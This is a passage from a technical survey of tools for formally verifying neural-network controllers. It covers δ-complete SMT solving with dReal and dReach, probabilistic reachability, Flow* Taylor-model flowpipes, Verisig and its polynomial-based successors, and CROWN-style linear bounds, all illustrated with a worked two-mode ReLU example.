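dReal can decide the query "x1 ≥ 1.2" without bisection. In the lower mode, x0 lies in [−1, 0.6], so h1 lies in [0, 0.6], h2 in [0, 1] and u0 in [−0.3, 0.5]. This makes x0 + u0 at most 1.1, so the box is empty. In the upper mode, x0 lies in [0.6, 1], h2 is 0, u0 lies in [−0.5, −0.3] and x1 is at most 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. Neither mode can reach 1.2, so the answer is unsat.

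Ruling out the other unsafe side, "x1 ≤ −1.2", takes one more round of propagation. In the lower mode, the same intervals allow x1 to be as low as −1.3, a false alarm like the one in the first section. But dReal can also propagate backwards, from x1 to x0. Since x0 = x1 − u0, with x1 at most −1.2 and u0 at least −0.3, x0 is at most −0.9. For such x0 the network's output u0 is at least 0.45, so x1 is at least −0.55. This contradicts x1 ≤ −1.2, so the box is empty.

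For "x1 ≥ 0.8005", pruning again eliminates the lower mode quickly. In the upper mode, the lower bound on x0 rises from 0.6 to 0.9205, 0.9846, 0.9974 and 0.99998 in successive rounds. In the fifth round it passes 1, which empties the box and proves unsat. A solver that stops pruning earlier because the gains have become small may return δ-sat, which the definition also allows.

### What each neuron and each step costs

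Each control step of the example adds four variables: two for the neurons, one for the network's output and one for the next state. With the initial state, six steps make 25 variables. Halving each variable's range once produces 2²⁵ boxes, or about 33 million. A VerticalCAS network has 100 hidden neurons and nine outputs, so encoding ten seconds of that benchmark neuron by neuron takes more than 1,000 variables. Each step also adds a disjunction over the modes, which multiplies the number of mode sequences.

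In principle the solver only has to bisect the starting state x0, since the equations determine everything else once x0 is known. How well this works depends on how tightly pruning bounds the later states when x0 is narrow, and interval arithmetic is poor at this. Suppose x0 lies in [0.2, 0.4]. The network's output then lies in [−0.2, −0.1], and adding the intervals puts x1 in [0, 0.3]. The true range is only [0.1, 0.2], because the output depends on x0, which interval addition ignores. Each step halves the width of the true interval but increases the width of the computed one by half. After ten steps, the computed interval is about 58 times as wide as the starting interval, while the true one is about a thousandth as wide.

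The remedy is to start from narrower boxes, but this takes a lot of computation when the starting state has several uncertain variables. The competition's quadrotor has six, so halving each starting interval ten times gives 2⁶⁰ boxes, or about 10¹⁸. Pruning backwards from the unsafe set removes many of them early, but the worst-case running time is still exponential.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) add in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that dReal and Z3 typically scale poorly with networks partly because they make little use of graphics processors and parallel computation. Their own rival tool processes tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics card. dReal can run several jobs in parallel, but on ordinary processor cores. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) reports that limits on the control input worsen the scaling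 problem, and avoids adding them to the SMT query by building saturation into the controller.

### dReach and hybrid automata

dReach writes these formulas automatically from a hybrid automaton and passes them to dReal. Its steps are mode changes, not time steps. For each one, the formula contains the state on entering the mode, the state on leaving it and the time spent there, up to a maximum M. A true/false variable for each mode and step records which mode is active, and extra constraints make exactly one of them true. The formula then requires that the trajectory start in an allowed state, follow the mode's differential equation between entry and exit, satisfy a jump condition at each change, and end in an unsafe state. The jump condition combines guard and reset.

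In a model of a bouncing ball with air drag, the ball changes from falling to rising when its height x is 0, and its velocity v becomes αv. In the model weakened by the tolerance δ, the ball may bounce whenever |x| ≤ δ, and its new velocity may differ from αv by up to δ.

Invariants complicate the encoding because they must hold at every moment spent in a mode, not only at entry and exit. The formula needs a "for all times t" inside the "there exists", which raises the worst-case complexity above NP even for simple dynamics. If a mode's equation allows several trajectories from the same state, the formula would also have to range over whole trajectories. Gao and colleagues avoid this by assuming that at any given time, either all of these trajectories satisfy the invariant or none do.

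They tested dReach on a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory. Some of the results:

| Model | Modes | Mode changes | Variables | δ | Answer | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart muscle cell | 4 | 3 | 62 | 0.001 | unsat | 5.2 |
| Heart muscle cell, larger version | 8 | 23 | 293 | 0.001 | δ-sat | 135 |
| Electronic oscillator | 3 | 11 | 174 | 0.01 | unsat | 1.0 |
| Quadcopter | 4 | 3 | 161 | 0.01 | unsat | 2.8 |
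| Quadcopter | 4 | 3 | 161 | 0.01 | δ-sat | 13.8 |
| Bouncing ball with drag | 2 | 20 | 126 | 0.01 | δ-sat | 39 |
| Prostate cancer treatment | 2 | 2 | 41 | 0.002 | δ-sat | 363 |

The number of variables is a poor guide to the running time, since the cancer model has the fewest and took the longest. Running time also depends heavily on the method used to enclose solutions of the differential equations. Gao and colleagues give an example with three equations and no terms above quadratic. Flow* encloses its solutions efficiently, but dReach does not finish in reasonable time because the package it uses, CAPD, produces enclosures that blow up.

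None of these models contains a neural network, although the heart model includes a sigmoid curve. A sampled controller changes the control input at each sample, so every control step is a jump. The cruise-control benchmark has 50 control steps, so it would need about twice as many jumps as the deepest run in the table, with a network evaluation at each.

dReach can also search for a design instead of a failure. In Liu, Kong and colleagues (2014), in *Towards Personalized Prostate Cancer Therapy Using Delta-Reachability Analysis*, the hybrid system is a patient whose hormone treatment stops when a blood marker falls to one threshold and resumes when it rises to another. The question was whether any pair of thresholds prevents a relapse for 365 days. For two of three hypotheses about how resistant cancer cells grow, the answer was unsat after 4 and 5 seconds, meaning that relapse was unavoidable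 in the model. As the clinical data included a patient who had avoided relapse, Liu and colleagues rejected both hypotheses. The third gave δ-sat after 472 seconds, and they used it to suggest thresholds for individual patients.

The rejections rest on exact answers, given the model and its fitted parameters, while the treatment schedules rest on δ-sat. Whenever dReal is used to find something that works, the result rests on δ-sat and has to be checked separately. *Finding Photonics Circuits via δ-weakening SMT* (2025), for example, uses dReal to design optical circuits.

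### Adding probabilities

For models with random parameters, SReach (Wang, Zuliani and colleagues, 2014) uses sampling to estimate how likely the system is to reach an unsafe state. It draws a value for every random variable, runs dReach on the resulting non-random system, and counts how often the answer is δ-sat. A statistical test determines when there are enough samples. In the experiments, the target was an error of at most 0.01 with 99% probability. One example needed 658 samples and took 11,291 seconds. Reusing the results of repeated samples cut the time to 3,296 seconds, and running on four cores cut it to 2,120.

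The abstract describes the verdict for each sample as always correct, but a δ-sat verdict is correct only up to the tolerance. False alarms raise the estimated probability of failure, so the error is on the cautious side. The result is still a statistical estimate rather than a proof.

In *Probabilistic bounded reachability for hybrid systems with continuous nondeterministic and probabilistic parameters*, Shmarov and Zuliani (2014), who developed the tool ProbReach, compute an interval guaranteed to contain the probability that a system becomes unsafe. Their method divides the range of the random parameters into boxes and runs two dReal queries on each box. The first checks whether any value in the box makes the system unsafe, and an unsat result shows that the whole box is safe. The second checks whether any value keeps the system safe, and an unsat result shows that the whole box is unsafe.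 If both return δ-sat, the method splits the box.

Suppose x0 in the two-mode example is uniformly distributed over [−1, 1] and we want the probability that x1 is at least 0.72. This happens when x0 is at least 0.9, so the true probability is 0.05. With boxes of width 0.125, dReal can prove that x1 stays below 0.72 in every box except [0.875, 1], which holds 6.25% of the probability, so the answer lies between 0 and 0.0625. Splitting that box lets dReal prove that every value in [0.9375, 1] leads to x1 ≥ 0.72, which raises the lower bound to 0.03125. Further splits narrow the interval around 0.05.

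Only the unsat answers count towards the bounds, so the tolerance cannot make the bounds wrong. For systems whose only uncertainty is in continuous random parameters, Shmarov and Zuliani prove that the interval can be made arbitrarily narrow, but the number of boxes needed grows quickly with the number of random parameters.

### Other solvers

Whether dReal is the right solver depends mostly on the arithmetic in the formula.

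| Solver | Arithmetic | Answer when a solution seems to exist |
|---|---|---|
| Z3, Yices | linear and polynomial, no cosine | exact solution |
| cvc5 | linear and polynomial, also accepts cosine | exact solution, or "unknown" |
| Marabou | built for linear constraints and ReLU networks | exact solution |
| iSAT | polynomial, sine, exponential, over bounded ranges | candidate box |
| dReal | polynomial, sine, exponential, differential equations, over bounded ranges | δ-sat with a box |

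The two-mode example is piecewise linear, so Z3 or Marabou can decide "x1 ≥ 0.8005" exactly and there is no reason to accept a tolerance. With tanh in place of the ReLUs, or a pendulum as the plant, the choice narrows to cvc5, iSAT and dReal. iSAT is older than dReal and, like it, combines Boolean search with interval propagation. Its probabilistic extension, SiSAT, did not support continuous random parameters as of 2014, according to Shmarov and Zuliani.

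To measure how much the arithmetic matters, Cao and colleagues collected 81 Lyapunov and barrier functions and had the SMT solvers Z3, cvc5, Yices and dReal try to prove their defining conditions. The solvers proved all 41 cases for systems with polynomial equations, in 1.65 seconds on average, but only 18 of the other 40. The conditions in the 22 unproved cases were also true, since Cao and colleagues' full method had already proved them with help from the proof assistant Lean. Raising the time limit from 30 to 900 seconds per condition let the solvers prove only one more case.

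In one of the failures, the condition contained a cosine, which ruled out Z3 and Yices, and its variables were unbounded, which ruled out dReal. The remaining solver, cvc5, timed out. The proof that Lean eventually accepted needed only a few elementary inequalities, such as 1 + cos x ≥ 0.

Some tools that analyse a network on its own have also adopted SMT techniques. NeuralSAT, an entrant described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), combines a Boolean search with a numerical solver, as SMT solvers do. When a combination of choices leads to a contradiction, it records the reason so that the search does not repeat it. It uses over-approximations of the network instead of exact arithmetic. NeuralSAT took part in every benchmark of the competition's regular track.

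### dReal in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use dReal, but there is little sign of further development. In May 2026, the installation instructions in its repository named version 4.21.06.2, which, judging by its number, was released in June 2021. The Python Package Index offered the same version in October 2026, with ready-made Linux packages only up to Python 3.11. A November 2024 list of the project's repositories shows that dReal was last updated in June 2024 and ProbReach in October 2024. gitmoss.fyi's *dReal* (2025), an entry in a small catalogue of tools, lists dReal as unmaintained.

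Z3, by contrast, received several changes on a single day in July 2026. One of that month's fixes to Z3 (2026) concerned a polynomial formula for which the solver had answered "sat" or "unsat" depending on the random seed. Programming errors can cause wrong answers even in a solver that uses exact arithmetic or has a proof of δ-completeness, because the proof covers only the algorithm, not the code.

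Independently checking each unsat answer would reduce this risk. dReal's website describes an option that writes out a proof of an unsat result, and a separate program that validates the proof. The repository for the current version, dReal4, does not list this option.

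## Flow*: enclosing all trajectories with Taylor models

When dReal adds intervals, it ignores how the network's output depends on the state, so the computed interval in the previous section kept growing while the true one shrank. A Taylor model keeps track of this dependence by storing each quantity as a polynomial in the starting state, together with an interval guaranteed to contain the polynomial's error. Flow* uses Taylor models to enclose every trajectory of a system over a finite horizon, and several tools for neural controllers build on Flow*.

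### Taylor models and their arithmetic

Taylor models come from Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino, who used them to bound the solutions of differential equations. Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan, in *Taylor Model Flowpipe Construction for Non-linear Hybrid Systems* (2012), define a Taylor model of order k for a function f over a box D as a pair (p, I). Here p is a polynomial of degree at most k, I is an interval called the remainder, and

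f(x) ∈ p(x) + I for every x in D

At the centre of D, p must also match f in value and in all derivatives up to order k, so f must have those derivatives. A higher order usually means a smaller remainder. For the function x₁e^(−x₂) + 2x₂ sin(x₁), with both variables between −1 and 1, Chen and colleagues give a remainder of [−1, 1] at order 3 and [−0.1, 0.1] at order 4.

Sums and products of Taylor models are again Taylor models:

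(p₁, I₁) + (p₂, I₂) = (p₁ + p₂, I₁ + I₂)

(p₁, I₁) · (p₂, I₂) = (p₁p₂, B(p₁)I₂ + B(p₂)I₁ + I₁I₂)

B(p) is an interval that contains all values of p on D. If the product p₁p₂ has a degree above k, the tool bounds the excess terms with interval arithmetic and adds the resulting interval to the remainder, a step called order lowering. The tool handles sines, exponentials and similar functions using their power series.

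Take the one-variable update x' = x − 0.5x², with x in [0, 1]. Plain interval arithmetic puts x in [0, 1] and 0.5x² in [0, 0.5], so x' lies in [−0.5, 1]. The true range is [0, 0.5], because x' rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 0.5 at x = 1. For the Taylor model, write x = 0.5 + 0.5r with r in [−1, 1]. Substituting gives

x' = 0.375 + 0.25r − 0.125r²

At first order, the polynomial is 0.375 + 0.25r. The squared term, which lies in [−0.125, 0], becomes the remainder. The polynomial ranges over [0.125, 0.625], and adding the remainder gives [0, 0.625].

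A second-order model keeps the squared term and has no remainder at all, yet bounding each of its terms separately still gives [0, 0.625]. The model is exact, and the loss occurs only when the tool reads off a range. The benefit shows up one step later, because the next update starts from the polynomial and not from the range:

| Enclosure | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | [−0.5, 1] | [−1, 1] |
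| First-order Taylor model | [0, 0.625] | [−0.016, 0.539] |
| Second-order Taylor model | [0, 0.625] | [0, 0.492] |
| Exact range | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.375] |

A first-order Taylor model represents the state exactly in the dReal example, where the computed interval kept growing. The network's output there is −0.5x, so the state is the polynomial 0.5x₀ after one step and x₀/1024 after ten, and the remainder is zero throughout.

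### The wrapping effect

With more than one variable, intervals also overestimate the true set through the wrapping effect. Suppose a system rotates its state by 45° at every step and starts in the square [−1, 1]². After one step, the true set is the same square standing on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it is [−√2, √2]². If the tool keeps only the box, the next step rotates that box and encloses it in a larger one, [−2, 2]². Each step multiplies the width by √2. After eight steps, a full turn, the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. This growth doesn't come from curvature or the network, since a rotation is a linear map.

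Taylor models avoid this growth for the main part of the set. Both coordinates are linear polynomials in the starting coordinates, and after eight rotations they give the original square again. But the remainder is still an upright box, so it grows by a factor of √2 per step. A remainder of one millionth reaches a width of about 1 after 40 steps. Once the remainder is large, Taylor models are hardly better than intervals, and most later refinements of the method are ways to keep it small.

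Flow* uses preconditioning, a change of coordinates chosen to suit the current set. For the rotating square, coordinates that turn with it keep the remainder's box aligned with the set, which eliminates the growth. Each piece of the result is then a composition of two Taylor models. *Property-Directed Verified Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2020) points out that using this output takes a lot of computation. One has to multiply out and rearrange the two polynomials before comparing a piece with the unsafe set, or even plotting it.

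### Building a flowpipe

A flowpipe is a sequence of sets that together contain every trajectory over the time horizon. Each set, or segment, covers every moment in a short time interval. Chen and colleagues illustrate the construction with dx/dt = 1 + x² and x(0) in [0, 0.5].

The first job is to find a polynomial in the starting state x₀ and the time t that approximates the solution. Picard iteration does this by feeding a guess into the right-hand side and integrating:

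new guess = x₀ + ∫ (1 + guess²) dt, from 0 to t

Starting from the constant guess x₀ and dropping all terms above degree 4, the first pass gives x₀ + t + x₀²t. The second gives

p = x₀ + t + x₀²t + x₀t² + t³/3

A third pass returns the same polynomial, so the iteration stops. This equation has an exact solution, tan(t + arctan x₀), but the procedure does not use it, which matters because most nonlinear equations have no such formula.

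So far p is only an approximation. To get a guaranteed error bound, the tool picks a trial remainder I and runs one more Picard pass on the whole Taylor model p + I. If the result is p + J with J inside I, the true solution lies within p + I, because the pass brings candidate solutions closer together and leaves only the true solution unchanged. Otherwise, the tool tries a larger I. In the example, over 0.2 units of time, a trial remainder of [−1, 1] comes back as [−0.6, 0.82], which lies inside it. The returned interval is also valid, and the tool can repeat the pass to tighten it considerably, since the actual error stays below 0.01. Setting t to the end of the segment then gives a Taylor model for the states at that time, from which the next segment starts.

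The first implementation was a prototype. In their paper on the released tool, *Flow\** (2013), Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan describe the integration of nonlinear systems as often quite fragile, with many settings to adjust. Flow\* therefore lets the user set a maximum remainder and adjusts the time step or the polynomial order to stay under it. It can start from the largest allowed time step and halve it until the remainder fits, or keep the time step fixed and raise the order of the polynomials, beginning with the variables whose error is too large. The 2013 version could not adapt both at once. The user also sets a time horizon and a maximum number of mode changes, and the result covers only behaviour within both limits.

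On a 14-mode benchmark that models a vessel moving through a fluid with drag, Flow* took 567 seconds with fixed settings, 117 with adaptive steps and 61 with adaptive orders. For a model of a diabetic patient on automatic insulin control over six hours, the corresponding times were 1,655, 382 and 212 seconds. Adaptive orders may have been faster partly because those runs used fixed steps two to five times as long as the original ones.

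Flow* had mixed results against VNODE-LP, an established program for rigorous integration. On a two-variable chemical oscillator, VNODE-LP took 1.9 seconds and Flow* took 8.2. On a nine-variable biological model with one choice of starting set, Flow* finished in 153 seconds, while VNODE-LP exceeded the one-hour limit even though the experimenters had split the starting set into small pieces for it. VNODE-LP's main difficulty was with large starting sets, which safety questions usually involve.

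Chen, Sankaranarayanan and Ábrahám (2015) wrote in *Flow\* 1.2* that tools based on plain intervals, including dReach, generally had difficulty with more than four variables. The far larger counts in the dReach experiments refer to variables in the unrolled formula, which contains several copies of each state variable.

Flow* also fails on some systems. The 2012 prototype found no valid remainder for a five-variable model of a steam-engine governor, even with steps of 0.0001. On a 12-variable model of blood-vessel growth, it succeeded only with steps of 10⁻⁸ and reached time 0.000002. In *Neural Abstractions* (2023), Flow* could not verify two systems whose derivatives are unbounded, because a Taylor model is built from derivatives. It also failed on a third system, whose equations are well-behaved but heavily nested, because the errors grew too large before the end of the time horizon. The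 paper's method approximates the equations with a neural network, then turns that network into a hybrid system with simple dynamics and many modes. Flow* accepts such systems but handles large numbers of modes poorly, so the experiments used SpaceEx for them instead.

### What remains in discrete time

For a discrete-time system x' = f(x), the tool can substitute the current Taylor model directly into f, so it skips integration, including the Picard iteration and the search for a remainder that passes a test. The calculation for x − 0.5x² above was a complete reachability step. The remainder still grows, and the tool still has to lower the polynomial's order. Without order lowering, squaring the state at every step would give a polynomial of degree 1,024 after ten steps.

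Flow* already implements this operation to handle resets. To push a Taylor model through a reset x' = P(x), Chen and colleagues replace P with its Taylor polynomial, compose it with the model's polynomial, and bound the replacement error with interval arithmetic. A discrete-time system is then a hybrid automaton that only jumps. Each mode has dx/dt = 0 and zero duration, and the update equation is the reset.

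The feature list from RWTH Aachen University, where Flow* originated, includes polynomial differential equations, polynomial guards and invariants, and polynomial resets, but no separate discrete-time mode. Encoding control steps as jumps has the drawback that each step uses at least one jump, as in dReach, and the deepest run in the 2013 experiments had 10 jumps. An update containing a sine also has to be approximated by a polynomial before it can serve as a reset.

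Researchers who work in discrete time tend to use Flow*'s Taylor model code and write their own loop around it. Le, McCandless and colleagues did this in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026) to verify controllers that choose their actions by gradient descent, a step-by-step search for the action that minimizes an objective function. They model the physical system in continuous time and each step of the search as a mode with no continuous dynamics.

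A flowpipe for the differential equation covers the moments between control steps, whereas a chain of composed maps gives the reachable set only at the sampling instants, even when the map is exact.

### Verisig: a network as a differential equation

Flow* has no notion of a neural network. The first way around this was to disguise the network as something Flow* already handles, and Verisig does it with a property of the sigmoid function σ. Its slope can be computed from its value:

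dσ/dx = σ(x)(1 − σ(x))

Ivanov and colleagues fix an input x and define g(t) = σ(tx), where t is an artificial time. At t = 0, g is σ(0) = 0.5. At t = 1 it is σ(x), the value wanted. In between, the chain rule gives

dg/dt = x · g(1 − g)

To evaluate a sigmoid neuron, one can therefore start g at 0.5 and integrate this equation for one unit of time. For x = 2, g rises from 0.5 to σ(2) ≈ 0.881. The same method works for tanh, starting from 0 with dg/dt = x(1 − g²).

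A layer of N neurons needs 2N variables: N for the rising values and N for the neurons' inputs, which stay constant during the integration. Each layer is one mode. When the artificial clock reaches 1, the system jumps to the next layer, and the reset computes the new inputs from the weights and offsets, sets the values back to 0.5 and restarts the clock. The last jump writes the network's output into the control input. This translation is exact, so all the approximation error comes from Flow*. Because Flow* represents the variables as polynomials in the starting state, it preserves the output's dependence on that state.

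Mountain Car, the first case study by Ivanov and colleagues, has a discrete-time plant. A car with a weak engine must back up one slope of a valley before it can climb out the other side. At every step, its position p changes by its velocity v, and v changes by 0.0015u − 0.0025 cos(3p). A network with two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid neurons and a tanh output chooses the acceleration command u, between −1 and 1. A run earns 100 points for reaching the top and loses 0.1u² at every step. Reinforcement learning researchers consider the task solved when the average score over 100 trials is at least 90. Ivanov and colleagues set out to prove a score of at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4.

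They had to divide this range into 13 intervals, some only 0.005 wide, because the network's behavior varies greatly with the starting point. Flow* verified 12 of them, taking 465 to 1,424 seconds each and about three hours in total. The proofs also show that the car arrives within 112 steps, and within 100 from most positions. Flow* could not verify the thirteenth interval, [−0.6, −0.59], and a simulation from −0.6 scored only 88. The failed proof therefore reflected a real weakness in the controller, which probably arose because few training runs had started there.

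In the second case study, a quadrotor with six state variables follows a planned path past obstacles and must stay within 0.32 metres of it for 30 control steps. The network has two hidden layers of 20 tanh neurons and picks one of eight actions. The starting positions fill a square 10 centimetres wide, with all velocities zero. Ivanov and colleagues cut the square into 16 parts and verified all of them, taking 647 to 3,534 seconds per part and seven and a half hours in total. The eight discrete actions made this harder than Mountain Car, because when a set of states straddles the border between two actions, the tool has to follow both, and the number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

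They also measured how the time for a single pass grows with network size, using networks of two to ten layers with 16 to 128 neurons per layer. For comparison, they encoded the same networks as mixed-integer linear programs, which are optimisation problems where some variables must be whole numbers. That method was faster on networks that were small or had few layers, but its running time grew exponentially with depth, while Verisig's grew linearly because each layer adds one mode with the same kind of equations.

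Verisig's main weakness is that it scales poorly with layer width. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems* (2021) credits it with preserving dependencies but criticizes it because the number of variables grows with the number of neurons and because it excludes ReLU. One pass through a 128-neuron layer requires integrating a system with 256 variables to compute what a processor can compute with 128 calls to a standard function.

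### Polynomials in place of the network

Later tools replaced the network with a polynomial plus an error interval instead of including the network itself in the differential equations. This replacement has the same form as a Taylor model and can be substituted directly into the plant's equations. Zhang and colleagues compare several of these tools, which differ mainly in how they obtain the polynomial.

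For ReLU networks, Sherlock (2019) fits a polynomial to the network's output on the current set of states, then uses mixed-integer linear programming to find the largest gap between the polynomial and that output. In the two-mode example, the polynomial would be −0.5x and the gap would be zero. In the lower mode, x' is then 0.5x for x in [−1, 0.6], which gives [−0.5, 0.3]. This range is exact, whereas adding intervals raised a false alarm.

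ReachNN, from the same year, uses Bernstein polynomials, which need only the network's output at evenly spaced points. For one ReLU on [−1, 1], the Bernstein polynomial of degree 2 uses the values 0, 0 and 1 at the points −1, 0 and 1, and is (x + 1)²/4. It is never below the ReLU and exceeds it by at most 0.25, at the kink. Raising the degree to 4 reduces this gap only to 0.1875, so approximating a kink closely takes a high degree. But the method covers any network with a Lipschitz constant, whatever its activation functions, and has a provable error bound, as Fan, Huang and colleagues state in *ReachNN* (2020). Their tool, ReachNN*, estimates the error by sampling, which suits graphics cards because the samples are independent. The number of samples limits the method, since with six inputs and degree 4 in each, the polynomial alone requires 5⁶ = 15,625 evaluations of the network.

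Verisig 2.0 (2021) stayed with sigmoid and tanh but dropped the detour through artificial time. It passes Taylor models through the network directly, and adds preconditioning and shrink wrapping to control the remainder. Shrink wrapping replaces a Taylor model that has a large remainder with a slightly larger set that has none. In the simplest version, a variable whose range is [a, b] becomes

(a + b)/2 + ((b − a)/2) · s, with s in [−1, 1]

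The accumulated error is now part of the polynomial, so later steps can track it exactly. However, this step wraps the set once, because the new set is an upright box. Doing this at every step of the rotation example would bring back the growth by a factor of √2 per step, so a tool should do it only when the remainder has become large.

POLAR, which entered the yearly competition in 2022, also works through the network layer by layer, but it includes ReLU. It uses Taylor polynomials where the activation function is smooth and Bernstein polynomials where it has a kink. Since an activation function has a single input, these polynomials are cheap to compute however many inputs the network has. On the two-mode example, giving each ReLU its own degree-2 Bernstein polynomial leads to

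N(x) ∈ −0.5x + [−0.125, 0.125]

The two squared terms cancel, but the two error intervals add. The lower mode then gives [−0.625, 0.425], which is wider than Sherlock's interval but still far from the unsafe states beyond 1.2. Fitting the network as a whole can capture the cancellation between two kinks, which treating each neuron separately misses. *POLAR express* (2024) presents a later version, with installation instructions and examples, for engineers who want to verify their own controllers.

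It is hard to judge from published comparisons how much faster or tighter each of these tools was, because the comparisons usually come from the developers of a competing tool. Zhang and colleagues report that their DeepNNC was on average 37 times faster than Sherlock, 56 times faster than Verisig 2.0 and 768 times faster than ReachNN*. But DeepNNC, the sampling tool from the first section, depends on an estimated Lipschitz constant, while the Taylor model tools aim for bounds that hold without one.

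The experiments by Le and colleagues show what the Verisig line can do in 2026 and how much computation it takes. Their controllers run a few steps of gradient descent instead of a network, but the verification problem is similar because a long chain of smooth operations still links the measurement to the action. For a cart-pole, one component of the gradient is a fraction with 31,158 terms in the numerator and 486 in the denominator. Ordinary shrink wrapping works badly here, because the planned future actions add many variables and a box fits poorly in high dimensions. Le and colleagues therefore wrap the physical variables and the controller's variables separately. They also give some remainders their own temporary variables, so that errors can cancel instead of adding up.

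With both techniques, computing the reachable sets for five seconds of operation took 4,237 seconds for a planar quadrotor and 19,570 seconds (almost five and a half hours) for the cart-pole, each on a single processor core. Without shrink wrapping, the enclosures were too loose to verify anything. The quadrotor's starting position was uncertain by only 0.01 millimetres in each direction, and the cart's by only 0.1 millimetres in total, so covering a realistic range of starting positions would take a great many such runs.

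### Flow* inside CROWN-Reach

None of these tools took part in the 2026 competition, but Taylor models are still used there. JuliaReach applies its own Taylor model library to the plant and uses zonotopes, the sets that first-order Taylor models describe, for the network. Sasaki and colleagues report that its developers rewrote the Taylor model code that year, partly because changes to the Julia compiler had slowed the old version.

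CROWN-Reach uses the Flow* library itself. A separate verifier for standalone neural networks bounds the controller's output between two linear functions of the state. Since the current state is already a Taylor model in the initial state, substituting it into these functions gives the control input as a Taylor model in the same variables, with the gap between the two functions included in the remainder. Flow* then integrates the plant over one control step with this input held constant, and the cycle repeats. Where the enclosure is too loose, CROWN-Reach splits the set of states and analyzes each part separately.

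The competition's benchmarks all have continuous-time plants, so this arrangement uses Flow* for its intended task. Unlike in Verisig, the number of neurons does not affect the number of variables in the differential equations. The bounds on the network can be computed on a graphics card and scale to very large networks, while the Taylor model computations run in parallel on several processor cores.

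## Bounding the network inside the loop

CROWN-Reach passes the controller's output to Flow* as two linear functions of the state rather than as a plain range, which preserves information about how the control depends on the state. If a tool computes separate ranges for the state and the control and then adds them, it has to allow for every combination of the two, including those in which the controller acts in the wrong direction. Numerical analysts call this the dependency problem, and it affects interval arithmetic whenever the same quantity appears more than once in a formula. In a feedback loop, it causes the analysis to lose the stabilizing effect that makes the system safe.

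In the lower mode of the two-mode example, where x lies between −1 and 0.6, the true range of x' is [−0.5, 0.3]. Interval arithmetic gives [−1.3, 1.1], which causes a false alarm. The lower bound of −1.3 combines x = −1 with a control of −0.3, which the network outputs only at x = 0.6.

### Two lines around a ReLU

The remedy is to bound the network's output between two functions of x, starting with a single neuron. Only unstable neurons need an approximation, since the others already act as linear functions. Suppose an unstable neuron's input y ranges from some ℓ below zero to some u above zero. The graph of ReLU bends upwards, so the straight line between the endpoints (ℓ, 0) and (u, u) lies on or above it:

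ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

From below, any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1 is valid:

ReLU(y) ≥ αy

Li and colleagues use these bounds in α,β-CROWN, the network verifier that CROWN-Reach builds on. For the first neuron in the example, y = x, ℓ = −1 and u = 0.6, so the upper line has slope 0.6/1.6 = 0.375. For the second, y = −x, ℓ = −0.6 and u = 1, and the slope is 0.625. Choosing α equal to these slopes makes each pair of lines parallel:

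0.375x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 0.375x + 0.375

−0.625x ≤ ReLU(−x) ≤ −0.625x + 0.375

The network subtracts half of the first neuron and adds half of the second. An upper bound on N therefore takes the lower line of the first and the upper line of the second, which gives −0.5x + 0.1875. The lower bound is −0.5x − 0.1875 by the same reasoning. Adding x gives

x' ∈ 0.5x ± 0.1875

and therefore [−0.6875, 0.4875]. The false alarm is gone.

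Other values of α give other valid bounds. With α = 0 for both neurons, the range of x' is [−1, 0.6]. With α = 1 it is [−0.5, 0.3], which is exact because the lines meet the true function at the ends of the interval, where the extremes lie. Elsewhere the α = 1 lines are up to 0.5 away from the true function, while the parallel lines are never more than 0.1875 away. The best α depends on whether the bound is used to compute the range now or as a line to carry into the next step. α,β-CROWN searches for good values by gradient steps. Any α in [0, 1] is sound, so stopping the search early still gives a valid bound, though it may be looser.

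### Deeper networks and curved functions

For a network with many layers, CROWN (the bounding method inside α,β-CROWN) works backwards from the output. It starts with the quantity to be bounded, written as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons. It replaces each neuron by its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the weight, and substitutes the formula for that neuron's input. This gives a weighted sum of the previous layer's neurons, and CROWN repeats the procedure until only the network's inputs remain. The resulting linear function reaches its minimum over a box when every input with a positive coefficient is at its lower end and every other input is at its upper end.

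One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. It also needs the bounds ℓ and u for every hidden neuron. The tool can compute these by treating each neuron as the output and running the same procedure on the layers before it. Interval arithmetic would be faster, but it discards the dependencies between neurons at every layer, whereas the backward pass lets terms cancel all the way to the input.

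The method extends to any operation that fits between two linear functions. Where a sine curve bends downwards, a secant (a line through two of its points) bounds it from below and a tangent from above. Where it bends upwards, the roles swap. For a product xy, the starting point is that (x − ℓ_x)(y − ℓ_y) cannot be negative when ℓ_x and ℓ_y are the lower limits of x and y. Multiplying out gives

xy ≥ ℓ_y x + ℓ_x y − ℓ_x ℓ_y

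and three similar inequalities complete what optimisation researchers call the McCormick envelope. Sigmoid, tanh and division have their own bounds, so a tool can treat the whole update f(x, N(x)) as one function and bound plant and network together. The price is one gap per nonlinear operation, and the gaps add up over a long horizon.

### Sets that carry the dependence

Many reachability tools represent the states as a geometric set and push that set through the network. JuliaReach uses zonotopes. A zonotope consists of all points c + ξ₁g₁ + … + ξₘgₘ, where c is the centre, the vectors g are called generators, and each ξ varies independently between −1 and 1. A linear layer maps a zonotope exactly. For an unstable ReLU, the tool uses two parallel lines and adds a new ξ for the position between them. In the example, x = −0.2 + 0.8ξ covers [−1, 0.6], and one step gives

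x' = −0.1 + 0.4ξ − 0.09375ξ₁ + 0.09375ξ₂

The parallel linear bounds gave this same range. Every unstable neuron adds a generator at every control step, so the tool must eventually merge generators, which enlarges the set.

CORA's polynomial zonotopes also allow powers and products of the ξ's, so the set can be curved. CORA replaces each activation function with a polynomial plus an error term. With the degree-2 polynomials from the POLAR example, x' lies in [−0.625, 0.425].

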